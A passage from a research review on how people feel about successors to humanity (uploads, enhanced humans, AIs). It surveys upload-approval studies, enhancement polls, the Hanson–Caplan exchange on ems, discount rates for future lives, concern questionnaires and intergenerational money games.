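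The beings in these studies were also mostly subordinates. They served in shops, worked in mines or waited for someone to press a button, and part of what people felt for them may have been sympathy for the weak. Successors would hold the power that humans now have, and sympathy for a subordinate robot is weak evidence of whether people would want it to have that power.

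## Attitudes to enhanced, uploaded and other posthuman descendants

Suppose a couple edits their children's genes, their grandchildren get brain implants, and a later generation uploads itself. The family line continues throughout, and much of the culture could survive, but the human body changes and eventually disappears. Someone who mainly wants her family to continue could accept every step, while someone who wants Homo sapiens to continue would object at some point. The step she objected to would show which kind of continuity she cares about.

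Researchers have mostly asked more immediate questions, such as whether one man was right to upload himself or whether people would want a chip in their own brain. The answers give only indirect evidence of what people think of posthuman descendants.

### One man's upload

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) gave 952 people in the United States and Finland a short story about a scientist. Tiny machines in his brain replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's function to a computer. Then the machines shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one measure of approval.

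The researchers varied the story in two experiments at a public library in Finland. In the first, with 160 visitors, the scientist's mind moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Approval did not differ significantly between the four versions, and the researchers concluded that people object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up. That conclusion is too strong, because with about 40 readers per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation, and without a version in which nobody's mind moved, it could not show that people objected to the transfer. It would also be surprising if the android made no difference, since a humanlike body increased people's concern for AIs in other experiments.

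The second experiment, with 221 visitors, varied whether the scientist's heart kept beating after his brain activity stopped. This also made no detectable difference, and the result is somewhat more reliable because about 110 visitors read each version.

Participants' own traits predicted their answers better than the details of the story did. People who put more moral weight on purity, which covers decency, chastity and the sacred, approved less in all four samples, and science fiction fans approved more. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters also approved less in both samples with a reported result. In the last sample, 303 Finnish students, each extra point on the seven-point science fiction scale went with 0.21 points more approval, so the keenest fans would score about 1.3 points higher than otherwise similar people with no interest in the genre. But the traits in that analysis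 explained only about a tenth of the variation in approval.

People who are easily disgusted by sexual matters disapproved more, but sensitivity to germs did not predict disapproval. On average, participants rated the scientist's actions below 3 out of 7 for being disgusting or "dirty". Laakasuo and colleagues speculate that people prone to sexual disgust object to treating a mind as a thing. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo says the group has repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust and still can't explain it.

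The science fiction result may not mean that familiarity makes people more accepting, because people who already like strange futures probably seek out such stories. If familiarity does make people more accepting, opposition should fade as the idea spreads, but familiarity doesn't always improve opinions of a technology. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, Americans who know a lot about the algorithms that social media companies use to find false information are more likely to call them bad for society (47%) than good (40%), while those who know a little lean the other way.

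### Escaping death or leaving an heir

In the second library experiment, people who were more anxious about death approved of uploading slightly more, perhaps because they saw it as a way to go on living. Someone could want that for themselves without caring who succeeds humanity.

Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide approved more of the upload, and infer that readers did not see it as suicide. But they describe a high score on their scale as meaning acceptance of suicide. If that description is correct, the people who approved more were those who accept suicide, and they may have thought that a man can do as he likes with his own life. The effect also disappeared once the analysis included participants' other moral views.

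*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) reports how 1,007 English speakers online judged a similar story. Approval, again on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.58 among people who thought consciousness ends at death, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved a little less. All three averages are close to the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant was roughly neutral about the scientist. About 65% of the sample were atheists or agnostics, so a more religious public would probably have approved less.

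*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo and colleagues, 2021) draws on the same participants and links approval of uploading to Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people. The researchers worry that antisocial people might be especially likely to upload themselves. Approving of uploading is very different from choosing to be uploaded, but if uploads did become humanity's heirs, who was uploaded first would matter a great deal.

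In all these studies, participants judged an adult who risked only himself. A participant could believe that the scientist died and left behind a program that feels nothing, and still defend his right to try. Many people may believe something like this, since Caviola and Ladak's participants tended to doubt that even a childhood friend whose neurons had been replaced with chips could still feel. Lukewarm approval of one upload therefore doesn't show that people would accept a world of uploads.

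### Polls on uploads and hybrids

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 59% of Americans opposed uploading human minds to computers in 2023. It also reports that 71% supported a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans and 72% a ban on robot-human hybrids. Support for a ban on sentient AI was about the same, so human descent does not seem to have made respondents more accepting.

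These figures may overstate the opposition. As with the ban on sentient AI, some opponents might have chosen a neutral answer if one had been offered. Respondents may also have pictured cyborgs from films, or a rich minority dominating everyone else, rather than their own great-grandchildren.

Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2026) did offer a neutral answer in *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement*. They asked 1,001 residents of Dubai whether, in an ideal future society, they would like people to use robotic or virtual bodies for 16 purposes. Moving one's consciousness into such a body to become immortal was the least popular, with 34.9% in favour, 35.2% against and 30.0% neutral, while 52.7% favoured extra limbs and 58.1% favoured new senses. Adding to the human body was more popular than leaving it, but the question about leaving it also mentioned immortality,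 which some people may reject for religious reasons.

The Dubai sample contained roughly equal numbers from six groups of nationalities, so it does not represent the city. Although 85% of participants had a positive view of robots, they split evenly on uploading, which suggests that uploading would have less support among a public less enthusiastic about robots.

### For oneself and for society

Around 2021, Pew surveyed American adults about smaller changes, including two that could be early steps in a gradual transformation: a brain chip that lets people process information far faster, and gene editing that greatly reduces a baby's risk of serious disease.

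| | Brain chip | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|
| Would not want it for themselves or their baby | 78% | 49% |
| Would see widespread use as meddling with nature | 63% | 52% |
| Expect most people, or most parents, to feel pressure to use it | 60% | 73% |
| Expect better decisions (chip) or quality of life (editing) | 24% | 39% |
| Expect these to get worse | 31% | 18% |

Of those asked, 78% would refuse the brain chip and only 56% called it a bad idea for society, so at least 22% would refuse a chip without calling its widespread use bad. These people might only dislike the thought of surgery and have no objection to enhanced descendants.

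With gene editing, the difference is reversed. About half of Americans would want it for their own baby, but no more than a third called it a good idea for society. Some parents must therefore want it for their child without endorsing it for everyone, possibly because they would not want their child to be the only one in the class without it. If many parents felt that way, humanity could change a good deal even though most people never favoured the change.

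But most people probably answer the two kinds of question similarly. *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology* reports experiments in which people's willingness to use a brain-computer interface correlated at 0.83 with how morally acceptable they found it.

People care more about the purpose of a change than about whether it puts a machine in the body. In Pew's survey, 77% favoured brain chips that help paralysed people move and 71% favoured gene editing to treat an existing illness, but 74% opposed using gene editing to make babies more attractive. A series of popular treatments could therefore add up to a change in humanity that most people would reject if it were presented all at once.

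Pew also asked what would make gene editing for babies more acceptable, and 48% said it would help if the changes did not pass to future generations. This is the survey's closest measure of a wish to keep descendants unchanged. But some of these respondents may only fear that a mistake would be permanent, which is a concern about safety more than about preserving the species.

Americans were already wary of human enhancement before the recent boom in AI. In a 2016 Pew survey of 4,726 adults, 69% were very or somewhat worried about brain chips and 68% about gene editing, according to Scientific American's *Americans are wary about body enhancement technologies*. Opinion may have changed again since Pew's later survey.

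### Who will count as human

In *Three Futures*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) describes a Twitter poll in which 1,539 people estimated how many "humans", in whatever sense they liked, will ever exist. The answers fell into a low group and a high group, so he put two more precise questions to about 95 people: how many future creatures most people today would call human, and how many would call themselves human, even if we might disagree.

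The table shows the clusters Hanson found by fitting a statistical model to the answers. For comparison, about 0.1 trillion humans have lived so far.

| Cluster | We would call them human | They would call themselves human |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% of answers, around 0.8 trillion | 45%, around 1 trillion |
| Middle | 39%, around 25 trillion | 30%, around 40,000 trillion |
| Above 10^20 | 11% | 25% |

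In the middle cluster, the second number is about 1,600 times the first. Many of these respondents seem to expect a future full of beings who call themselves human but whom we would not recognise as human. On the narrow definition, humanity could be extinct by then.

The polls are weak evidence even of what people expect, because the respondents chose to take part and the bottom row of the table is based on about 10 people in one column and 24 in the other. The respondents gave forecasts, which do not show whether they would welcome such a future. Hanson didn't specify what the creatures would be made of or where they would come from, so an AI that called itself human would count too.

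### A score of 4.9

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society of "ems", or mind uploads. His fellow economist Bryan Caplan asked him to rate various futures from 0 for the worst case to 10 for the best, and published the answers in a post for Econlib (2016). Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans carry on without AI until they die out naturally. He gave 5 to reaching the age of ems, and 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year after that.

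On these numbers, reaching the age of ems adds 3 points, and losing all biological humans soon afterwards subtracts only 0.1. Hanson gave the higher score because he thought civilisation would then have a decent chance of continuing further, so the 3 points don't necessarily mean that he prefers ems to people.

Taken literally, the scores would justify accepting a high risk of extinction. Suppose one path leads either to ems without biological humans, which scores 4.9, or to immediate extinction with no heirs, which can't score below 0. To maximize the expected score, Hanson should choose that path over a future of humans alone as long as the chance of extinction was below 59%. He may not have meant the numbers to be taken so literally, and he told Caplan that he was an expert on facts, not values.

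Caplan was appalled that anyone could treat imminent human extinction as a minor downside of progress. If robots wiped out mankind, he wrote, it would be the worst thing that ever happened, and even an infinite number of ems would not make it less bad. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

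Hanson replied in the comments that a drop of 0.1 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. This is a fair answer to the charge of indifference, since 2% of an astronomical number is still astronomical. But it doesn't answer the charge that he has his priorities wrong, because that depends on how the loss compares with the gain, and on his scale the gain easily outweighs the loss.

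The two were also describing slightly different events. Hanson scored an extinction without saying how it happened, while Caplan imagined a massacre. Hanson accused Caplan of believing that only creatures made of the right atoms can be conscious or matter morally. Caplan doesn't say in his post whether he thinks ems would have no feelings or would not matter morally even if they did, but his verdict would be the same either way.

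### Four heirs side by side

There seems to be no published study in which people rank ordinary humans, enhanced humans, uploads and AIs as possible successors to humanity. Some of the 12 futures in Tegmark's survey included cyborgs and uploads, but respondents chose only their favourite. The AIMS researchers asked about several of these beings separately, and their questions concerned banning or opposing them rather than who should succeed us.

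A useful ranking would tell participants that all four groups would be equally numerous, equally happy and equally peaceful in how they took over.

| Ranking | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Ordinary humans first, the other three level | Attachment to the species as it is |
| Ordinary and enhanced humans level, then uploads and AIs level | Attachment to biology, or doubt that anything on a computer can feel |
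| Ordinary humans, enhanced humans and uploads level, AIs last | Attachment to human descent |
| All four level | Concern for future minds of any kind |

Telling participants that all four groups are happy would not remove the doubt in the second row, because many would not believe it. Participants in the chatbot study similarly doubted that digital humans could suffer as we do. Researchers would have to compare the rankings of participants who believed the description with the rankings of those who did not. They would also have to tell participants how much human culture each group kept, since some people might prefer AIs that loved Mozart to descendants who had forgotten him.

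A reader of Caplan's post proposed a simpler test, in which people rate from 1 to 10 how terrible it would be if everyone woke up tomorrow inside a computer, mentally unchanged and able to buy a robot body for almost nothing. Nobody would lose their family or culture, so anyone who found this terrible would have to be mourning the human body or doubting that the people in the computers were the same people as before.

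## Questionnaires and hypothetical choices that measure concern for future generations

People may care less about whoever succeeds us simply because those successors will live later. Intergenerational concern is the weight people give to the lives and welfare of those who will live after them. Economists usually measure it by asking people to choose between saving lives now and saving more lives later, while psychologists tend to use questionnaires. Most of these methods assume that later generations will exist and will be human. The answers are therefore better evidence of how much people care about later generations than of whether they want there to be any.

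### Forty-four lives in a century for one today

Suppose someone thinks that saving N lives in t years is exactly as good as saving one life today. Her discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future life counts for less than a present one, is

r = N^(1/t) − 1

Here r is the annual rate at which a respondent discounts future lives, not the chance of recovery from near-extinction discussed earlier. If she considers 45 lives in 100 years equal to one today, r is 45^(1/100) − 1, or about 3.9% a year. If she considers one life in 100 years equal to one today, r is zero.

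Few people could say what their own N is, so researchers infer it from choices. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) describes three telephone surveys of American households. In one version, respondents heard that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now, and that the government could afford only one of two programmes, one to save the 100 and the other to save the 200. After they chose, the interviewer changed the number of future lives to make the rejected programme more attractive and asked again. The table shows the median answers.

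| Lives saved in | Survey | Respondents | Future lives equal to one today | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | US, 1991 | 475 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | US, 1991 | 480 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | Maryland, 1990 | 462 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | Washington, D.C. area, 1991 | 528 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | Maryland, 1990 | 442 | 44 | 3.8% |

These rates are slightly lower than the formula gives, because Cropper and colleagues compound continuously and not once a year.

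The rate falls steeply as the horizon gets longer, so no single rate describes what people want. At the five-year rate, saving one life today would be worth saving about 20 million lives a century from now, but the typical respondent asked for 44. Economists find the same pattern when people choose between sums of money.

Respondents also disagreed enormously. When the lives were 100 years away, 47% would rather save 100 people today than 7,000 later. At every horizon for which Cropper and colleagues plotted the answers, about 10% chose the future programme even when it saved fewer lives. The median of 44 future lives to one present life is therefore sensitive to small changes in the answers. If three percentage points more had chosen the present at 70 to one, the median would have been 70 or higher, and chance alone could shift the share by that much in a sample of this size. The yearly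 discount rate is less sensitive, since a median of 70 would only raise it from 3.8% to about 4.3%.

Some of this discounting may reflect general impatience rather than attitudes toward later generations. Over five years, respondents discounted money at a median rate of 20%, not much higher than the rate for lives, and those who always wanted the money now discounted lives more than other respondents did.

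Having children under 18 at home raised a person's discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points for horizons of 25 years or more, although one would expect parents to care more about the future. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents most want to protect their children while they are still children. If so, a high discount rate can result from devotion to the next generation, and we can't use it to measure how much someone wants her family line to continue.

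### What happens when the question changes

Shane Frederick suspected that the discount rates came largely from the wording of the question. In 2003 he reported a survey of 401 people that used several versions of it. According to the legal scholars Sunstein and Rowell (2007), he measured preferences between generations in seven ways and got "dramatically different" results. In one version, most people considered it "equally bad" whether pollution killed one person next year or one person a century from now, which implies a discount rate of zero.

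*Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes another of Frederick's questions. People chose between a programme that would save 300 lives in their own generation and one that would save 100 lives in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty per cent chose the equal split. Anyone who only added up lives, and discounted later ones at all, would have preferred to save all 300 in their own generation.

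But many people value equality for its own sake. The same 80% might also have rejected a programme that saved all 300 lives in their grandchildren's generation, which would show that they preferred equality, not that they were particularly concerned for the future. The words "your children's generation" also make people think of their own families, while Cropper and colleagues' respondents chose between anonymous strangers.

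Graham and colleagues put similar questions to a representative sample of nearly 10,000 British adults. Each person chose one of three policies for either saving lives or preventing severe floods. The policies spread the benefits differently over the same three generations. A minority chose the policy that did most for their own generation, while most people chose one that benefited later generations at least as much. But two of the three policies seem to do that, so someone choosing at random would have had a two-in-three chance of picking one of them.

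Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to choose between saving lives now and saving lives 100 to 100,000 years from now, and varied how certain each rescue was. In one study, participants on average valued a 50% chance of saving one person today as much as a 58.4% chance of saving one person in 100 years. In the next study, with new participants, the future option saved ten people, and the average fell only slightly, to 51.8%.

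Participants who valued each future life separately should have accepted a much lower chance of success when ten people could be saved rather than one. If a 58.4% chance of saving one person is good enough, so is a 5.84% chance of saving ten. But the implied value of one future life fell from about 86% of a present life to about 10%. Participants seem to have judged the two rescues largely by their chance of success and given little weight to how many people they would save.

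The table compares these questions for people living 100 years from now or, for the 300 lives, up to two generations from now. The rates in the last four rows come from applying the formula above to Law and colleagues' averages.

| Question | Typical answer | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lives now, or how many in 100 years? | 4,400 | 3.8% |
| Is a death next year worse than a death in 100 years? | Equally bad | 0% |
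| 300 lives in your generation, or 100 in each of three? | 100 in each | 0%, or a liking for equal shares |
| One life now at 50%, or one in 100 years at what chance? | 58.4% | 0.16% |
| One life now at 50%, or ten in 100 years at what chance? | 51.8% | 2.4% |
| One life in 100 years at 50%, or one now at what chance? | 36.5% | 0.32% |
| Ten lives in 100 years at 50%, or one now at what chance? | 42.7% | 2.5% |

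Law and colleagues averaged only the answers of participants who switched clearly from one option to the other at every time distance. In the version that produced the 58.4% figure, 154 of 489 people did so. This excluded anyone who always chose the present, however good the odds for the future, so the full sample may have cared less about future people than the averages suggest.

Sunstein and Rowell conclude that it is "far from clear" that anyone can base discounting on people's actual preferences. They also ask why the preferences of people now alive should decide what later people are owed. Governments can fairly ask this, but it is no objection to measuring the preferences. The instability of those preferences is a more serious problem, because it suggests that many people have no settled view of how many future lives are worth one present life and form one when a researcher asks.

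### Doubt that looks like indifference

Some people choose the present because they doubt that anyone can keep a promise about the distant future. A reader commenting on *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* argues that a time traveller choosing whether to save a life in 1800 or in 1900 could be confident that either rescue would work. But a charity that offers to save 500 lives in 500 years for a small donation, the reader says, is surely running a scam.

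Let v be the weight a person gives to a future life compared with a present one, and c how likely she thinks it is that the future programme really makes the difference it promises, if she takes the present one to be certain. The number of future lives she needs is then

N = 1/(c × v)

Someone might answer 44 because they trust the programme completely and value a future life at a forty-fourth of a present one, or because they value both equally but think the programme has a 2.3% chance of doing what it promises. Someone who gives the same answer but puts that chance at 10% values a future life at about 0.23 of a present one. Researchers can't distinguish these people using the life-saving question alone, just as they can't tell from a low rating for a robot whether someone doubts that it feels or doesn't care whether it does.

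Respondents' explanations suggest that doubt affects their choices. In the Washington survey, Cropper and colleagues asked everyone who had always chosen to save lives now, rather than 25 or 50 years later, to give their reasons. About 31% said that technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Neither is a reason to value later people less. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which sounds more like indifference, though some may also have meant that nobody can plan that far ahead.

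Law and colleagues tested the effect of doubt directly. They told some of their 1,803 participants that, according to experts, we can be at best 10% certain that our efforts will reduce the risks facing future generations, and told others 90%. The higher figure raised participants' confidence by about 1.2 standard deviations, but it raised their concern for people in the distant future by only 0.24 standard deviations on a questionnaire and 0.19 on a rating of moral obligation. An earlier version with 960 people produced effects of similar size that were not statistically significant.

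Before they saw the experts' figure, participants who were one standard deviation more confident scored about half a standard deviation higher on the questionnaire. If this were entirely because doubt reduces concern, a rise of 1.2 standard deviations in confidence should have raised concern by about 0.6, but concern rose by less than half that. The rest of the correlation might arise because people who care little about the future find reasons to call it hopeless. But Law and colleagues also ran an experiment that encouraged participants to care about later people, and they conclude that confidence drives concern and not the reverse. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything. Participants may also have repeated the experts' figure without believing it, in which case doubt has a larger effect than these results suggest.

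Doubt about whether a future rescue would succeed doesn't seem to fully explain why people favor rescues in the present. When Law and colleagues stated the odds for both rescues, participants still required better odds for the future one, especially when it was further away in time. Some may have replaced the stated odds with their own without realizing it, since it is hard to believe that anyone has a 60% chance of saving a particular stranger 10,000 years from now. The researchers call this "unconscious realism", and it limits any attempt to remove doubt by telling people to ignore it.

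Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting one's own future welfare from discounting the welfare of other people alive in the future. A 40-year-old who chooses between saving lives now and saving lives in 25 years might be among those saved either way, so only choices with longer horizons are clearly about other people.

### What a discount rate does to the human future

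H, the value of the lost human future, depends heavily on which of these answers we use. Suppose that the same number of people live in every future year and that we discount each year at a constant annual rate r. The whole future is worth 1/r years of present life. At 3.9%, that is about 26 years, of which everything more than a century away contributes about seven months. Someone who really discounted at this rate would hardly care about the loss of humanity's distant future.

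Law and colleagues' participants gave very different answers. When each option saved one person, they valued a 50% chance of saving someone in 100,000 years as much as a 21.8% chance of saving someone today, so the distant life counted for about 44% of a present one. If nearer lives count for at least as much as distant ones, the next 100,000 years are worth more than 40,000 years of present life. When the future option saved ten people, the equivalent chance was 29.6%, so each distant life counted for about 6% of a present one. On the same assumption, the next 100,000 years would be worth at least 5,900 years of present life. Even this lower figure is more than 200 times what the constant rate gives for the whole future.

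The weight people give to later lives also fell much more over the first 100 years than a constant rate based on the later decline would predict. Between 100 and 100,000 years ahead, it fell only from about 73% to 44%. *Discounting Beyond Death*, which used an online questionnaire with 138 people, reports a similar idea, that people may value later generations less as their connection to them weakens, but stop discounting further once those generations are strangers. This makes sense if the discounting reflects closeness, because people feel hardly any closer to a stranger in the year 3000 than to one in the year 30,000.

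These participants said how they would divide rescues among people who would exist anyway, not how much they valued humanity's survival. Multiplying their answers by the length of the future assumes they would want those future people to exist. Someone who shares Narveson's neutrality about creating happy people could save future people as readily as present ones and still see no loss in an empty planet. It is also possible to favor saving one person today over any number of people in the future, yet be appalled at the prospect of there being no future people at all.

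### Questionnaires on moral circles, legacies and the distant future

Questionnaires ask people directly about their attitudes, which avoids the arithmetic. Three of them cover different things someone might mean by caring about the future.

The psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues published the Moral Expansiveness Scale in 2016. Respondents sort 30 entities into four zones: an inner circle of moral concern, an outer circle, the fringes, and outside the moral boundary. The entities include relatives, foreigners, murderers, chimpanzees, fish, trees and coral reefs. Each scores from 3 for the inner circle to 0 for outside the boundary, so the total runs from 0 to 90. High scorers were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental goals before their own interests, and more likely to say they would give their lives for others, including animals. They also volunteered more. The scale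 measures how widely a person's concern extends among entities that exist today, and the original list includes neither future people nor AIs.

Dan McAdams and Ed de St. Aubin designed the Loyola Generativity Scale in 1992 to measure generativity, the wish to guide the next generation and leave something behind. Its 20 statements cover, for example, whether respondents pass on what they have learned, expect people to remember them long after they die, and would adopt if they could not have children. People with higher scores report more generative acts, such as teaching someone a skill. This is some evidence that the scale is valid, but both measures are self-reported, and people who like to think of themselves as mentors may remember more mentoring.

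Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a top moral priority. On the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, by Stylianos Syropoulos and colleagues, respondents rate from 0 to 100 their agreement with 28 items about protecting the welfare of humans who will live 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now. Law and colleagues used a related measure in which participants moved a slider between "No moral obligation" and "Same moral obligation as someone living today" for people at different distances in time.

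Law and colleagues found that people answer the 28 items very consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.985, where 1 would mean that all the items move together perfectly. But people can answer similar statements consistently without acting on them. To test whether the scale predicts choices, the researchers had 499 participants complete it along with the version of the life-saving task in which the future option saved ten people.

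| What the researchers compared with the scale | Variation the scale explains |
|---|---|
| Certainty required to save people in 100 years, not one person now | 1% |
| The same for people in 100,000 years | 5% |
| Certainty required to save one person now, not people in 100,000 years | 11% |
| Share of all choices that favoured the future | 9% |

The links run in the expected direction, and all but the one in the first row are statistically significant, but they are weak. Someone who agrees strongly that we must protect people in the distant future is only slightly more likely to rescue them when someone alive today would have to die instead. A person can consistently think we owe a great deal to later generations and still believe that rescuing an identifiable person today comes first. We can therefore infer little from a high average score about what people would give up.

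The scale correlated more strongly with other attitudes, including support for laws that protect future generations and the view that governments and individuals should do more for them. Respondents could also express these attitudes without giving anything up. Volunteering is the clearest example of behaviour that any of the three questionnaires predicts, and it mostly helps people alive now. Choices with real payments and the discount rates that economists infer from house prices are stricter tests of concern for future generations.

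### A high score on one and a low score on another

The questionnaires and hypothetical choices differ in whose lives they cover, how far into the future they extend, whether they measure concern for later people's welfare or for their existence, and whether they include only humans.

| Instrument | Family or strangers | How far ahead | Welfare or existence | Must they be human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
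| Choice between lives now and later | Strangers | 5 to 100,000 years | Survival of people who would exist anyway | Yes |
| Choice between three generations | Both | Up to two generations | Survival or safety of people who would exist anyway | Yes |
| Moral Expansiveness Scale | Both | The present | Moral standing of beings that exist | No, but no AIs on the original list |
| Loyola Generativity Scale | Both, mostly people one can influence | One's lifetime and shortly after | Mostly guidance and legacy | Yes, in practice |
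| Longtermism Beliefs Scale | Strangers | 1,000 to 1,000,000 years | Welfare | Yes |

A person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A retired teacher who still tutors children and helps raise her grandchildren would score high on the Loyola scale, but she might think it absurd to worry about the year 100,000 and so score very low on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale. A childless philosopher who gives talks about the far future could show the reverse pattern. Someone who puts whales and forests in the innermost circle of moral concern would score high on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, and might think the whales and forests would be better off without humans. Even when the same participants answered the Longtermism Beliefs Scale and the choices about people 100,000 years ahead, most of the variation in one was unrelated to the other.

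No column in the table contains a direct question about whether humanity should continue. The Loyola scale comes closest for the family line and for culture, because a person who wants her work to outlast her presumably wants someone to be there to use it. But she could hand on her knowledge to an AI, and a high score doesn't show whether she would consider that a good legacy or no legacy at all.

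No published version of these instruments seems to measure concern for AI successors or posthuman descendants. The Moral Expansiveness Scale would be the easiest to adapt, since researchers could add an uploaded mind or a sentient AI to its list of entities. The responses would show whether people include such beings in their moral circle, but not whether they would accept them as humanity's successors, just as someone can place chimpanzees in the inner circle without wanting them to inherit the planet.

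If the Longtermism Beliefs Scale were reworded to ask about "AI successors" instead of humans, low scores would be hard to interpret. A respondent could score low because she doubts machines can feel, doubts we can help them, or does not want them to exist. A high score on the existing version doesn't mean she would object to AI successors. She may care about people a million years from now because she expects them to have lives worth living, and if she believed the same of AIs, she might think they had just as strong a claim to her concern.

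## Experiments with real money at stake for later people

People can agree that we owe a great deal to those living in the year 3000 without giving anything up, and high scores on the scales of concern only weakly predicted even hypothetical choices. Some researchers have therefore given participants real money and let them leave part of it to someone who takes part later. That person can't repay them, so whatever they leave is a revealed preference, though a small one.

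Choices made with real money can still be hard to interpret. A participant who keeps the money may care about the later person but think her own sacrifice won't make a difference.

### A pool of 100 units

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the intergenerational goods game. Each generation is a group of five people who share a pool of 100 units, and each person can take between 0 and 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next generation, but if they take more, every later generation gets nothing from it. Each generation has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts five generations on average.

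The players were Americans from an online labour market, who received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to $1 more. If 20 units are worth the full dollar, someone who takes a fair share of 10 gives up 50 cents. A series of groups that each took 50 units would earn an average of 250 units in total, compared with 100 if the first group took everything. But players earn nothing extra by taking less themselves, so one who cares only about money should take 20.

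When players chose freely, 68% took 10 units or fewer. But only 4 of the 20 first groups left a full pool for the second group. Two pools were still full for a third group, and none were full for a fourth. Most later groups had no decision to make, so the 68% figure is based on only 130 people.

A made-up round shows how a group can lose the pool even when most members spare it. The last column applies a voting rule the researchers tested next, which gives everyone the middle of the five amounts.

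| Player | Units taken in a free choice | Units received if the same amounts are votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 10 |
| E | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 58 | 50 |
| Pool for the next group | 0 | 100 |

In the free choice, E earns a dollar, the others earn 40 or 50 cents, and the next group gets nothing. The other four could have made up for E's 20 units only by taking an average of 7.5 units or less each, without knowing that anyone would take 20.

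If each player has a 68% chance of taking 10 units and otherwise takes 20, the chance that all five spare the pool is 0.68^5, or about 15%. This is close to the 4 in 20 that Hauser and colleagues observed. Most pools can therefore fail even when two-thirds of people are willing to give up money for their successors.

### What the vote changed

With the voting rule, all 20 pools survived to the end of their games. The rule wouldn't have saved them if everyone had been selfish, because selfish players would all have voted for 20.

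Voting helped because three restrained players were then enough to spare the pool, and because it raised the share of restrained players from 68% to 88%. To estimate how much each change mattered, the table gives the chance that a group spares the pool if its members decide independently.

| Share of restrained players | All five must hold back | Three of five must hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
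| 88% | 53% | 99% |

On these figures, the rule alone would have saved most of the pools, and the change in behaviour saved most of the rest. Hauser and colleagues think behaviour changed because many people cooperate only if they expect others to, and a binding vote protects them from being the only ones who lose out.

Voting also lowered the cost of saving the pool. Suppose again that each of the other four players has a 68% chance of holding back. In the free game, a player who takes 10 always gives up 50 cents, but she saves the pool only if all four others hold back, which happens 21% of the time. She therefore pays an average of about $2.34 for each pool she saves. In the vote, her choice matters only when the others split two against two, so she gives up 50 cents only when doing so saves the pool. Someone who would pay a dollar to save the pool, but not two, should therefore take 20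 in the free game and vote for 10.

The free game can therefore make people look less concerned about their successors than they are. But the vote can make them look more concerned, because voting for 10 costs 14 cents on average under the same assumptions. A player who only wants to feel generous might pay 14 cents but not 50.

Hauser and colleagues also tested voting under harder conditions. When they cut the chance of another group to 70% or 60%, later groups still found a full pool 94% and 89% of the time, respectively, compared with 6% in the free game. Players were willing to hold back even when there was a 40% chance that nobody would benefit. Pools survived less often when the threshold was 40 or 30 units, but later groups still found a full pool at least 71% of the time.

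The vote worked much less well when it bound only three of the five players. In the made-up round, if A, B and C vote while D and E choose freely, the group takes 60 units and the pool is lost. If E is one of the three voters and A and B choose freely, the group takes 48 and the pool survives. In the experiment, later groups found a full pool only 32% of the time. The researchers then used the players' decisions to simulate longer games. After 15 simulated generations, 84% of pools survived with a full vote and 1.5% with a partial one.

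In a laboratory experiment, Lohse and Waichman (2020), *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, also found that groups were unlikely to provide for later groups when contributions were voluntary. Letting members punish one another only partly solved this problem.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. Hauser and colleagues compared 128 countries and report that more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies. Their main index also counts secure and affordable energy, which benefits voters now. The correlation holds for the environmental part of the index alone, but democracies differ from other countries in many ways besides voting.

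### Leaving money for the next participant

Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, a psychologist at Duke University, has studied simpler choices in which one person decides what to leave to another. In a review of this research, Wade-Benzoni and Tost describe a study in which participants divided $7 between themselves and a later participant. They left more for someone coming later the same day than for someone coming in six months. A stranger doesn't matter less because they arrive later, so this looks like discounting, though some participants may have doubted that the researchers would still pass on the money after six months.

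In experiments covered by the same review, people in the earlier generation also considered a smaller amount fair to leave than people in the later generation did. Neutral advisers mostly agreed with the later generation. Someone can therefore sincerely believe she has been fair while leaving less than an outsider would consider fair.

How much people leave for those who come after them depends on what they think their predecessors intended. Medical Xpress' *How past intentions influence generosity toward the future* (2018) describes an experiment in which 80 people decided how much money to leave for the next participant. They learned that the previous participant had left them either the maximum or the minimum, and a lottery then either doubled that amount or cancelled it. Participants with a generous predecessor left more, even if the lottery had cancelled the gift. Four further experiments,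 some of them about imaginary fisheries and firms, found the same effect.

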